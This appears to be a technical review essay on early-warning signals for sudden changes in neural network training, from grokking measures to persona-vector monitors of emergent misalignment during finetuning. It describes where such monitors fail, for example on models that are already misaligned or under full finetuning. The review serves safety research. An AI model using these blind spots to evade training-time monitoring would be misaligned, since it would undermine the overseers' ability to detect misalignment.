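Computing these losses takes almost no extra time, but finding the mechanism probably took months of human analysis in the early 2020s. That analysis came too late for a warning, because Nanda and colleagues identified the key frequencies in the finished network and then applied them to earlier checkpoints. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out that Fourier transforms, which both measures use, are specific to modular addition. A mechanism can serve as a practical warning only if it recurs from run to run, as the previous-token head does in language models.

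### The local learning coefficient

Measures from singular learning theory don't require a known mechanism. The theory is a branch of statistics for models in which many weight settings produce the same behavior. Its main quantity, the local learning coefficient (LLC), describes how much room there is to change the weights around a solution without noticeably raising the loss.

If a network has a single weight *w* and its loss is *w*², the weights with a loss below a small tolerance lie in a narrow range around zero. Cutting the tolerance by a factor of 100 shrinks this range by a factor of 10. If the loss is *w*⁴, it is flatter near zero, and the range shrinks only by a factor of about 3.2. In both cases, the width of the range is proportional to the tolerance raised to a power. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is that power, which is 1/2 for *w*² and 1/4 for *w*⁴. With many weights,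 the range becomes a volume. A low LLC means that many nearby settings work almost equally well, so the solution is simple in the sense that it constrains few weights.

Singular learning theory suggests a reason for grokking. When two solutions have the same training loss, the one with the lower LLC becomes more probable as the amount of data grows. A network that groks would then be moving from a complicated solution that memorizes to a simpler one that generalizes. But in grokking the amount of data is fixed, and only training time increases. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates which solution is favored, which the theory can answer, from when training moves to that solution, which it can't.

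In small two-layer networks learning modular addition, measured over 100 random seeds, the local learning coefficient (LLC) closely followed the loss on unseen examples, although the estimate used only training data. The LLC rose to a peak before the networks generalized, then fell while accuracy on unseen examples climbed sharply. A measure of average curvature that takes less compute followed almost the same path until the transition was over.

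Billa reads these results as evidence that the LLC tracks transitions rather than predicting them. That may be slightly too strong, because the peak did come first. But nobody can recognize a peak until the curve has turned down, and by then generalization may be under way. In Billa's own smallest transformer, the LLC peaked at around step 400 and then declined continuously, with no distinct event before the model learned the hard tasks. Billa suggests that a single number for the whole network blends tasks that are at different stages.

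The LLC is also hard to compute. The usual method takes hundreds of small, noisy steps around a checkpoint and averages how much the loss rises. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) calls this "extremely non-trivial" and reports having to tune the sampler for stability. Cullen and colleagues treat only relative values as meaningful. In Billa's 405,000-parameter model, the estimate took about 11 seconds per checkpoint, compared with one second for RankMe, which measures how many dimensions the activations effectively use. The LLC's advantage is that it needs no labels and no guess about what the network will learn.

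### Separation between classes

When a network learns to sort inputs into classes, activations for inputs in the same class tend to move closer together and farther from those of other classes. *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) uses this pattern as an early warning of grokking. The inter/intra-class distance ratio (ILDR) is the average squared distance between class centers, divided by the average squared distance of examples from their own class center. It uses activations from just before the output layer, on labeled examples that the network hasn't trained on. If the average squared distance is 12 between centers and 4 from examples to their own center, the ratio is 3.

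The alarm goes off when the ratio exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. Golwala dates grokking from the first measurement at which accuracy on unseen examples passes 95%. In eight runs on modular multiplication, the alarm came an average of 950 steps earlier, with a standard deviation of 250. An alarm based on the shrinking size of the weights came 450 steps late on average. Single runs on other tasks gave these results:

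| Task | Grokking | ILDR alarm | Weight-size alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Step 4,400 | Step 4,000 | Step 5,100 |
| Division | Step 9,100 | Step 6,200 | Step 9,800 |
| Combining rearrangements of five objects | Step 20,200 | Step 5,400 | Step 7,600 |

ILDR gave 14,800 steps of warning on the last task, but tracking the size of the weights, a simple baseline, gave 12,600. ILDR's advantage was therefore 2,200 steps.

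The alarm's lead disappeared when the networks had more training data. With 40% of all pairs, grokking came at step 3,000 and the alarm 500 steps later. With 50%, both came at step 3,100. Golwala suggests that with more data, the internal and behavioral changes happen almost together. The alarm rule may also be responsible, because it can't fire before step 3,000, and by then the classes may already have separated enough to raise the baseline.

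Golwala also changed the training settings when the alarm went off. Cutting weight decay to a tenth of its value delayed grokking from an average of step 5,567 to step 16,267. Golwala takes this as a sign that ILDR tracks a condition behind the transition. But weight decay drives the transition in these networks, so the same cut might have caused a similar delay whether or not the alarm had gone off.

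One ILDR measurement took 136 milliseconds, compared with 3.3 milliseconds for a training step. Measuring every 100 steps added 41% to training time, and every 500 steps added 8%. This overhead should be smaller for large models, whose training steps take much longer. A more serious limitation is that ILDR needs labeled, unseen examples with clear classes. A team that has those can also track the loss on them, which is the most important baseline for ILDR to beat.

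### Fluctuations before a transition

Ecologists and climate scientists look for a different kind of warning, called critical slowing down. A system that is about to change may recover more slowly from small disturbances. The same reasoning applies to anything that settles toward a low point while noise pushes it around, including a network in training.

Suppose a ball sits near the bottom of a basin, at distance *x* from the lowest point. Close to the bottom, the slope is *kx*, where *k* is the curvature of the basin. At each step, the ball moves downhill by the slope times a learning rate *h* and receives a random push with variance *s*². Its next position is then (1 − *hk*)*x* plus the push. The factor *r* = 1 − *hk* is the share of a disturbance that survives one step.

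If the basin flattens, *k* approaches 0 and *r* approaches 1. Disturbances then last longer, and each position resembles the one before it more closely. The correlation between neighboring positions, known as the lag-one autocorrelation, is simply *r*. The variance *v* also rises. Once the fluctuations have settled into a steady pattern, *v* must equal *r*²*v* + *s*², which gives *v* = *s*²/(1 − *r*²). With the noise held constant, the numbers look like this:

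| *hk* | Autocorrelation | Variance, in units of *s*² | Steps for a disturbance to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 10.3 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 50.3 | 69 |

Critical slowing down gives a warning only if the current basin flattens. Suppose the basin keeps its shape while a second one beside it gradually becomes deeper than the first. The ball can stay in the first basin until an unusually large push carries it over the ridge. Until then, *k* stays the same, so the variance and autocorrelation do too. An observer can't tell from how abrupt the change looks whether the basin flattened beforehand. If grokking is a move between two competing basins, as Cullen and colleagues propose, critical slowing down might not give a warning.

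Training adds another complication, because the random push comes from the gradient and so scales with the learning rate. For small steps, the variance is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the curvature. Since most training runs lower the learning rate over time, the variance can fall even while the basin is flattening.

Hennick and Corlouer (2026) build a warning signal from fluctuations in the loss on individual examples. They record the loss on each of a fixed set of probe examples at regular intervals during training. Over a sliding window of these records, they compute the covariance between every pair of examples, which is positive if the two losses tend to rise and fall together. These covariances form a square matrix with one row per example, and its eigenvalues give the strength of each independent pattern of joint movement.

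The spectral heat capacity is the variance of these eigenvalues. It is high when one pattern dominates the rest. A second statistic, the participation ratio, is the square of the eigenvalues' sum divided by the sum of their squares, and roughly counts the patterns involved. For four examples whose losses each have a variance of 1, the values would be:

| Movement of the four losses | Eigenvalues | Spectral heat capacity | Participation ratio |
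|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Every pair correlated at 0.5 | 2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.3 |
| In lockstep | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 |

The idea is that a new ability affects many examples at once. Before the ability works, training has to start moving the weights in a direction that helps with all of them. Their losses should begin to fluctuate together at that point, possibly before the average loss falls. This could warn of some abrupt changes that critical slowing down doesn't cover. The method takes little compute because it needs only the loss on the probe examples and some matrix arithmetic.

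Hennick and Corlouer tested the spectral heat capacity on deep linear networks (simplified networks that are easier to analyze mathematically), grokking, induction heads and emergent misalignment. They already knew when each transition happened, and they report that the measure spiked beforehand in essentially all of these settings without tuning. This is an unusually wide range for one signal, but tests on known transitions can't show how often it would spike when nothing follows. The measure is also sensitive to scale. If the fluctuations double in size with their correlations unchanged, the eigenvalues quadruple and the spectral heat capacity rises sixteenfold, so a change in the learning rate could look like a warning.

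The researchers' main caution is about the choice of probe examples. If none of the examples depends on the new ability, the model's losses on them won't reveal it. A small random sample was enough in the simple test settings, but the researchers expect that examples for large models will need to be chosen deliberately. A team worried about emergent misalignment would have to include text on which a misaligned model and a normal one differ, so even this general method requires some idea of what to look for.

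### Theory or search

In the 1940s, economists argued over how to choose what to measure. In 1946, Burns and Mitchell published *Measuring Business Cycles*, a long statistical study similar in approach to their list of indicators. Tjalling Koopmans, an economist who favored explicit mathematical models of the economy, attacked it the next year in a review titled *Measurement without Theory*. He compared their work to Kepler's description of planetary orbits and asked for something closer to Newton's explanation of them.

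Koopmans argued that nobody can choose what to measure without some theory, so it is better to state the theory openly. He also thought that an unexplained regularity was a poor guide to policy, because a new policy might change the behavior that had produced it. He saw no sound way to judge, without a model of chance, whether a pattern in past cycles would continue.

Rutledge Vining defended Burns and Mitchell in 1949. He argued that discovering a hypothesis is different from testing one, and that Koopmans's methods were designed for testing. He thought economists didn't yet have a theory good enough to determine what they should observe. He also doubted that they had to start from individuals' decisions, as Koopmans wanted, since the economy as a whole might have regularities of its own.

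By Koopmans's reasoning, someone choosing among thousands of features in a neural network would choose the few that should change first according to a known mechanism. Knowing the mechanism also helps a team anticipate when the signal will fail. His point about policy applies directly to training, because a feature that changed before the behavior did in past runs may stop doing so when the team changes the data or the optimizer. The weakness of this approach is that a team may not know the mechanism behind the behavior it fears most.

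Vining's position favors a broad search, but a broad search is likely to produce false discoveries. Suppose a team tracks 10,000 features over ten runs, and each feature has an even chance of changing before the event in any run, regardless of what it represents. About ten features will change before the event in all ten runs by luck. Since much of a network changes early in training, the chance may be closer to 80%, in which case more than 1,000 features will do so. After another ten runs, about 115 would still have changed before the event every time. A search therefore produces a list of candidates, and the team has to report how many features it tried and test the best ones on new runs.

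Most signals in use combine theory and search. ILDR's formula comes from a classical statistical method for separating groups, but Golwala chose the threshold of 2.5 by trying values on one run. Theory can narrow the search, for instance to the layers and examples that the behavior should involve. If each candidate has the same 80% chance of success on each run, reducing the number of candidates from 10,000 to 20 lowers the expected number with perfect records after ten runs from over 1,000 to about two.

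## Measuring how far the signal leads

Once a team has dated the alarm and the behavioral change, it can subtract one from the other to get the lead time. But researchers more often report how well a signal separates good checkpoints from bad ones. A monitor can separate them almost perfectly without giving any advance warning, because most of the bad checkpoints come well after the change.

### From persona vectors to seven traits

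In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. They prompted a model to show a trait such as evil, prompted it again to suppress the trait, and took the difference between the activations. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that these vectors predicted and controlled the personality shifts that narrow finetuning produced. It also suggests that a fixed direction might work as a monitor because finetuning can have much the same effect as adding a constant vector to the activations. If that vector points along the "evil" direction, the model's position along that direction shows how far training has pushed it.

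A fixed direction can track a trait during training only if it keeps representing that trait as the model changes. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), directions taken from early pretraining checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model could still steer the finished model toward the same traits. This is encouraging, but a direction that can steer behavior may not measure it accurately.

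Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched for such directions instead of choosing them. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many separate features, on GPT-4o before and after harmful finetuning. They kept the ten features, out of 2.1 million, that most strongly raised misalignment when added to the activations and lowered it when subtracted. One of them, a "toxic persona" feature, sometimes predicted misalignment before any appeared in the model's graded answers, and they proposed using such features for early warning. However, this result doesn't give a lead time, and the search required models that were already misaligned.

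Nghiem and colleagues followed seven traits through finetuning: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they used five system prompts that call for it and five that call for its opposite. They paired every prompt with the same 30 questions and recorded one layer's activations at the last token of the input, which gave 150 recordings on each side. If *h*₊ and *h*₋ are the averages of the two sides, the trait direction is their difference, rescaled to length 1:

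*d* = (*h*₊ − *h*₋) / ‖*h*₊ − *h*₋‖

All seven directions come from the model before finetuning and stay fixed. Every ten training steps, the researchers ran the 115 neutral prompts and averaged the activations. They then measured how far this average had moved along each direction since the start. At checkpoint *k*, the movement along one trait is:

Δ*s* = (*h*ₖ − *h*₀) · *d*

In a toy model with two activations, if the activations move by (3, −4) and the harmlessness direction is (0, 1), the movement along that direction is −4, so the model has become less harmless by this measure. The seven numbers together form the drift vector. The researchers divided it by the length of *h*₀ because activations in one model can be about 80 times larger than in another.

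A random forest (an average of many decision trees) then predicted the misalignment rate from the drift vector. Nghiem and colleagues fitted one forest per model, using 624 graded checkpoints from 48 calibration runs on insecure code, jailbreak data, bad medical advice and ordinary math. The monitor flagged a checkpoint when its predicted rate exceeded 6%, the level that defines a dangerous checkpoint. The 36 test runs used three other datasets: number sequences with sinister associations, risky financial advice and subtle misinformation.

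### How well the monitor detects misalignment

On the 468 test checkpoints, the seven traits did better than every alternative that Nghiem and colleagues tried. These are some of them:

| Measurement | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Main direction of drift alone | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| "Evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
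| Overall size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Seven main components of the activation change | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |

The persona vector and the main direction of drift have the same AUROC but make opposite kinds of error. A monitor based on a sparse autoencoder reached an AUROC of 0.975 but missed 41.9% of the dangerous checkpoints. These differences matter because a team has to run its monitor at a single cutoff. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) found a similar gap for monitors of language-model agents, where a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 caught only 64% of cases at a cutoff set for 5% false positives.

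The choice of traits also mattered. Seven directions for qualities such as humor and formality missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%.

Harmless finetuning also changes a model, so a monitor could be reacting to finetuning in general. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) measured how consistently models answered questionnaires while playing a character. Consistency fell by an average of 75% after finetuning on insecure code, but also by 60% after finetuning on secure code, so this measure would be a poor warning sign on its own.

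Nghiem and colleagues checked for this problem with a dataset of stories that endorse recklessness in extreme sports. GPT-4o wrote a safety-conscious story for each of the same prompts, and the researchers finetuned every model on both versions. The reckless stories produced average misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, depending on the model, and the safe ones less than 0.5%. In Llama, the safe stories caused 72% as much drift as the reckless ones, but the monitor predicted 21% as much misalignment. The monitor was therefore using the pattern across traits as well as the amount of drift. Overall, it missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones, although in Qwen it missed four of the eight dangerous checkpoints.

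### When the alarm goes off

For the 24 test runs that became dangerous, the published counts imply these leads:

| Recorded lead | Runs | Model and data |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps early | 1 | Qwen on financial advice |
| 10 steps early | 3 | Llama on financial advice |
| Same checkpoint | 16 | The remaining runs |
| 10 steps late | 4 | Gemma on misinformation (3), Qwen on financial advice (1) |

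The median lead is zero, and this may overstate the true lead, because the change in behavior can be recorded up to ten steps after it happens. Twenty of the 24 runs gave no advance notice. The runs cover eight pairs of model and dataset, with three random seeds each, so they aren't 24 independent tests. Three of the four early alarms came from a single pair.

The behavioral dates are also rough. Each misalignment rate comes from one answer to each of 72 questions. If all the answers are scorable, a checkpoint rises above 6% with five misaligned answers but not with four. A single answer can therefore shift the recorded date of the behavioral change by one checkpoint, which is as large as most of the leads in the table.

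The monitor's design largely explains the result. The random forest learned to estimate the misalignment rate at the current checkpoint, and the alarm and the event share a threshold of 6%, so if its estimates were perfect, every lead would be zero. To get a forecast, a team could train the forest on the misalignment rate 20 steps later, and then test whether the drift vector predicts that later rate better than the current rate does.

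The error rates don't show this lack of advance warning. The 24 runs had 217 dangerous checkpoints, or about nine each. A monitor that went off one checkpoint late in every run, and made no other mistakes, would still catch 89% of the dangerous checkpoints with no false positives. If it went off one checkpoint early, it would miss none, but its 24 useful warnings would count as false positives, for a false positive rate of 9.6%. Scoring checkpoints separately penalizes an early alarm about as much as a late one.

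Nghiem and colleagues describe their monitor as a "low-cost checkpoint screening signal". A team can use it at every checkpoint and run a full behavioral evaluation only when it goes off. The alarm doesn't come before the behavioral change, but a team that would otherwise evaluate the model only at the end of a run would still learn of the change much sooner.

### Other models and training methods

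The main experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. Nghiem and colleagues also tested the monitor under conditions further from its calibration:

| Test | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Full finetuning of the same models | 21.7% | 0% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), calibrated on the four smaller models | 0% | 7.4% |
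| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion parameters), calibrated on the four smaller models | 100% | 0% |
| The same Qwen model, calibrated on its own runs | 16.4% | 0% |
| Finetuning from an already misaligned model | 100% | 0% |

Under full finetuning, the monitor still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.931, but its predicted rates were too low. Triggering the alarm at a predicted rate of 3.5% would have reduced the misses to 8.9%. Finding that cutoff required the test results, so it helps explain the misses but isn't a usable setting. Drift took about 60 steps to build up with LoRA but leveled off within ten steps under full finetuning. With one checkpoint every ten steps, a full finetuning run leaves almost no room for the signal to lead.

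The monitor has a more basic problem with models that start out misaligned. It measures change since the start of finetuning, and these models can stay misaligned without changing. Recalibrating on such runs didn't fix this. At danger thresholds up to 15%, the recalibrated monitor flagged every checkpoint, and at a threshold of 22% it missed 21% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of the safe ones.

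Calibration also depends on having seen enough dangerous runs. When Nghiem and colleagues left bad medical advice out of the calibration data and tested on it, the monitor missed 85% of the dangerous checkpoints in Llama and all of them in Qwen and Gemma. Rewording the system prompts used to derive the trait directions raised the miss rate in the main test from 1.8% to 8.8%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.989 to 0.984. The ranking of checkpoints generally transferred better than the cutoff, which is a serious weakness for an alarm because the cutoff determines when it goes off.

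Longer training required a different alarm. Drift accumulated slowly over harmless runs of 626 steps, and an alarm based only on the main direction of drift flagged about 69% of their checkpoints. The researchers added the training step as an input and a long harmless run to the calibration data. The new alarm caught every dangerous checkpoint in comparable harmful runs, and in each model it flagged an average of at most 2.8% of the harmless checkpoints.

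### Warning within a single response

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* studies the same problem over a few thousand tokens instead of a training run. Language models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit, here 4,096 tokens. The researchers labeled the first token of each loop as its onset and trained linear probes to raise an alarm before it. Their protocol, PREWARN, sets each monitor's threshold on separate validation data so that, for example, at most 5% of healthy responses trigger an alarm. It then compares the first alarm in each looping response with the onset.

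They included a rule that looks only at length and goes off when a response reaches the limit. Every looping response does so, and very few healthy ones do. The results at a 5% false-alarm budget include:

| Monitor | AUROC | First alarm came before the loop | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Apertus | 0.9994 | 66% | 172 tokens before |
| Length rule on Apertus | 0.9990 | 0% | 3,276 tokens after |
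| Random alarms on Apertus | 0.8901 | 25% | 985 tokens after |
| Probe on Llama | 0.9986 | 59% | 137 tokens before |
| Probe on Mistral | 0.9916 | 26% | 108 tokens after |

The third column counts only looping responses in which an alarm went off. The random alarms flag each token with a small fixed probability. Their AUROC is 0.89 because longer responses give them more chances to go off.

AUROC did not reflect the differences in timing because it depended only on the highest score in each response, wherever that score occurred. Shuffling a probe's scores within each response did not change the highest score or the AUROC, but the first alarm then came before the loop about 95% of the time. Erasing every score except the highest also left the AUROC unchanged, but the first alarm then came before the loop in 1% to 2% of cases. Neither altered monitor would be usable, despite having the same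 AUROC as the original.

Early warning also transferred less well to new prompts than loop detection did. On prompts from two sources held out of training, the Llama probe still caught almost every loop, but its first alarm came before the loop in only 20% of them.

### How the threshold can create a lead

Consider an invented monitor that always gives the true misalignment rate at the current checkpoint. It contains no information about the future. Here are its readings in two finetuning runs:

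| Training step | Run that becomes dangerous | Run that stays safe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1% |
| 20 | 1% | 1% |
| 30 | 2% | 2% |
| 40 | 3% | 3% |
| 50 | 5% | 3% |
| 60 | 8% | 2% |
| 70 | 13% | 3% |
| 80 | 20% | 2% |

The behavioral change is the first checkpoint above 6%, which is step 60. The lead depends entirely on where the team puts the alarm:

| Alarm threshold | Alarm in the dangerous run | Lead | Alarm in the safe run |
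|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Step 70 | −10 steps | None |
| 6% | Step 60 | 0 steps | None |
| 4% | Step 50 | 10 steps | None |
| 2.5% | Step 40 | 20 steps | Step 40 |

The same signal can lag, coincide with or lead the behavioral change, depending on the threshold. A team could use the ten steps of notice at 4%, but they exist because misalignment grows gradually, and the team could get the same notice by grading answers and acting at 4%. They don't show that anything inside the model changed first. A threshold of 2.5% gives more notice but also produces a false alarm.

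The repetition probes show how much the choice of alarm threshold can change the measured lead. For one probe, trained on a specially finetuned copy of Apertus, the median first alarm came 41 tokens after the loop began when the false-alarm limit was 1%, and 214 tokens before it when the limit was 5%. The probe's AUROC was 0.9991 in both cases, because only the threshold had changed.

A subtler version occurs when researchers date the signal at the start of its rise and the behavior near the end of its rise. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) tracks a signal called the commutator defect. To measure it, a program takes a training step on one batch of examples and then another on a second batch, returns to the starting weights, and takes the two steps in the opposite order. The defect is the distance between the two resulting sets of weights,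 adjusted for step size. It is large when the order matters, which indicates that the loss surface is strongly curved.

The paper counts the signal as starting at the first step where it exceeds both ten times its early level and an absolute value of 20. It counts grokking as starting when accuracy on unseen examples reaches 90%. In 12 runs, the signal started 600 to 1,600 steps before grokking, or 1,117 on average. But if accuracy takes 1,000 steps to climb to 90%, a signal that started rising at the same time as accuracy would appear to lead by almost 1,000 steps. To rule this out, the paper would have to report when accuracy first rose above its own early level. A follow-up by Xu (2026), *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, sets the behavioral threshold even later, at 98% accuracy in three consecutive evaluations.

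Recording an event later lengthens the reported lead as much as an earlier alarm would, but without helping anyone. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) works this out for hospital alarms. If doctors recognize an illness at hour 4, an alarm goes off at hour 6 and the event is recorded at hour 10, the alarm leads the event by four hours but trails the doctors by two. In the repetition study, human reviewers found that a language model had placed ten of 139 Apertus onsets between 380 and 1,250 tokens too late, so some alarms that came after a loop had started were counted as warnings.

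A fair way to measure the lead is to compare when the signal and the behavior each reach the same fraction of their total rise, such as 10%, 50% and 90%. If the signal reaches all three levels first, the order doesn't depend on choosing one particular level. The total rise is known only after the run ends, so these levels can't be used to trigger an alarm during training.

### Reporting a lead

An average can hide an unreliable alarm, so a report should list every run's lead, including the negative ones, and the runs where no alarm went off. Xu reports a positive lead in 11 of 11 runs on SCAN, a task that turns short commands into sequences of actions, but this count leaves out a twelfth run that grokked without a measurable positive lead. The individual leads are also more informative than the formula Xu fits, in which the lead is 0.149 times the grokking step raised to the power 1.18. For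 the slowest run, which grokked at around step 115,000, the formula gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, which is longer than the run had lasted.

The report should also state when and how the team fixed the alarm threshold, including any baseline period the threshold depends on. *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems* (2026) re-examined a monitor that had apparently given a median of 190 minutes' warning before machine bearings failed. The original analysis had defined normal operation as the first 20% of each bearing's life, which nobody can know until the bearing fails. Fifteen of 17 warnings came within a minute of the end of that period, so the lead mostly measured how much longer each bearing lasted. With a baseline period of fixed length, the median lead was 1.5 minutes, and the monitor succeeded on only six of nine bearings.

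The comparison with a simpler method was just as damaging, because under the same fixed rule a classical method warned of all nine failures, with a median lead of 74 minutes. For finetuning, one simple alternative is to track the model's score on the task it is learning. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models learning to write insecure code had reached an average of 93% of their final skill by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. An alarm set at 90% would have gone off in time in five of the seven runs that became misaligned. It isn't a good alarm, because it would also go off in every harmless run that learned its task, and a team would have to estimate the final skill in advance. But it shows that a positive lead alone is easy to get.

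Random alarms provide another baseline. Suppose a harmless run has 13 checkpoints, and an alarm goes off at each with a small fixed probability, chosen so that 10% of harmless runs have at least one alarm. If the behavioral change comes at the tenth checkpoint, this alarm goes off before the change in only 7% of runs. But among the runs where it goes off at all, about 70% of first alarms come before the change, because most of the checkpoints come before it. An internal signal that "came first in 70% of the runs where it fired" could therefore be no better than chance. A better measure is the share of all dangerous runs with an alarm before the change, compared with the same share for random alarms with the same false-alarm rate.

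Ranking skill and lead should be reported together. Howe's training-loss rule, for example, ranked runs almost perfectly but gave little notice. One way to combine them is to calculate the AUROC separately for different amounts of notice. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) does this for diagnoses, with an AUROC of 0.682 for those within the next 10 days and 0.644 for those within 730 days. For a training run, a team would drop every checkpoint after the behavioral change and measure how well the signal identifies those less than, say, 20, 50 or 100 steps before it.

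A predictor that scores well overall can do no better than guessing once the later cases are excluded. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* cites an evaluation of a widely used hospital model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's AUROC was 0.87 over all predictions, but 0.62 over those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, over those made before doctors had ordered the first relevant test or treatment.

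## Checking that the lead is not spurious

An internal signal can change before the behavior in every training run and still be unrelated to it. Almost everything in a network changes during training, much of it early, so many measurements will change before the network learns a late skill. Statisticians have studied spurious relationships like this since the 1920s, mostly in economic data, and most of their remedies also work for training runs.

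### Correlations between drifting series

Between 1866 and 1911, the Church of England's share of all marriages fell, and so did the death rate. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, calculated a correlation of 0.95 between the two. By the usual test, the odds against getting such a correlation by chance were many millions to one, but Yule called it "simply sheer nonsense".

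The usual test assumes that each observation is independent of the one before. But one year's death rate is close to the previous year's, so 46 years of data contain much less information than 46 independent observations. Yule illustrated the problem with two sine waves a quarter of a cycle apart. Their correlation over a full cycle is zero, but both waves are almost straight over a short stretch, so a short sample usually gives a correlation close to 1 or −1 and is least likely to give the true value of zero.

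Many measurements improve over a training run, so two of them can be correlated even if they are unrelated. Suppose the accuracy of a French grammar probe and the model's arithmetic score both rise over 200 checkpoints. Their correlation will be high even if grammar has no bearing on arithmetic. If the probe's accuracy levels off sooner, it will also seem to lead the arithmetic score.

Two series can appear related even if neither has a trend. A random walk is a series that adds a random step to its previous value each time. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated independent random walks of 50 points and tested whether some of them explained another. A test at the 5% level should find a false relationship about 5% of the time. These are the rates they found, first for the random walks and then for the changes from one point to the next:

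| Unrelated explanatory series | False relationships, original values | False relationships, changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 8% |
| 2 | 78% | 4% |
| 3 | 93% | 2% |
| 4 | 95% | 10% |
| 5 | 96% | 6% |

Network weights behave somewhat like random walks, since each training step adds a partly random update to the previous weights, so measurements that depend on them tend to drift too. The table also shows the danger of putting several internal measurements into one regression.

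Saving more checkpoints doesn't prevent spurious correlations. *Yule's "nonsense correlation" solved!* (Ernst, Shepp and Wyner, 2017) proved Yule's finding for the continuous version of a random walk. The correlation between two independent walks has a standard deviation of about 0.49, however long the walks are.

Other measures of correlation have the same weakness. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (Zhu and Xie, 2026) reports that distance correlation, which also detects curved relationships, averaged 0.50 between independent random walks of 5,000 points, compared with 0.025 between their individual steps. *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (Xie and Zhu, 2026) reports that standard tests of rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values, found a false relationship about 94% of the time with 2,000 points. The usual cutoff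 for Spearman's rank correlation at that length is 0.044, but the right cutoff for random walks is about 0.81.

### Searching for the best lag

In 1969 Coen, Gomme and Kendall reported that British car production could help forecast the Financial Times share index six quarters ahead. They removed a straight-line trend from 51 quarters of data, compared the series at many lags and built a model from the lags that fitted best. The estimated effect of car production was 14 times its standard error, and more than about twice usually counts as significant.

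Box and Newbold (1971), in *Some Comments on a Paper of Coen, Gomme and Kendall*, refitted the model without assuming that the errors in neighboring quarters were independent. The effect of car production on share prices fell to 1.8 times its standard error. They also found that the correlations were even stronger in the other direction, with share prices leading car production. Forecasting one quarter ahead by repeating the current share price gave an average squared error of 386, compared with 969 for the original model.

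Box and Newbold then applied the same method to five independent random walks. They removed the trends, paired the walks in all ten possible ways and chose the lag with the strongest correlation for each pair. All ten relationships were significant at the 5% level. The best lags ranged from 1 to 18 periods, and in some pairs the apparent leader and follower were reversed.

Sliding a probe curve along an accuracy curve until the two match can produce a match by luck, and choosing among layers, smoothing windows and thresholds makes this more likely. A team should therefore fix the lag and these other choices before it looks at the runs that will test them. The same precaution applies to formal lag tests, such as Granger's.

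### Changes, trends and separate runs

Granger and Newbold recommended analyzing changes instead of the original values when a series drifts. They cite a regression of British consumption on the money stock and a measure of spending. The adjusted R² (roughly the share of variation that a regression explains) was 0.99 for the original values and −0.03 for the changes. A team can test whether a rise in a probe score between two checkpoints predicts a later rise in the behavioral score. If the two curves only share a trend, most of the relationship should disappear in this test.

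Granger and Newbold didn't think that analyzing changes instead of the original values would always prevent spurious results, and suggested analyzing both. When they added measurement noise to their random walks, tests on the changes still found false relationships at about twice the intended rate. Probe scores and graded answers both contain this kind of noise.

Subtracting a trend line is riskier. It works if a series is a straight line plus independent noise, but Box and Newbold's random walks still seemed related after they removed the trends. In *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, Phillips and Durlauf (1988) analyzed the errors that arise when a regression wrongly assumes a fixed trend, a problem they call spurious detrending. Learning curves are also rarely straight. If two of them rise quickly and then level off, subtracting a line from each leaves two similar humps.

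Neither remedy helps much when the behavior changes only once in a run. A run with 1,000 checkpoints still gives only one example of a signal changing before an event, so the independent unit is the run, not the checkpoint. The most informative test is whether the behavior changes earlier in runs where the signal changes earlier. Howe's comparison of 30 language models that differed only in random seed is a test of this kind.

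The runs should have the same settings. A lower learning rate delays almost everything, so the timing of nearly any two milestones will be correlated across runs with different learning rates.

Even a test that counts runs can use the wrong comparison. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, the commutator defect rose before grokking in all 12 runs. The paper gives the probability of this happening by chance as 1 in 4,096, which assumes that the defect was equally likely to rise before or after grokking. But a signal that always rises early is more likely to come first. The average grokking step ranged from about 1,900 to 3,400, depending on the task, so any milestone in the first few hundred steps would probably have come first in all 12 runs too.

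### A collapse that comes before every late skill

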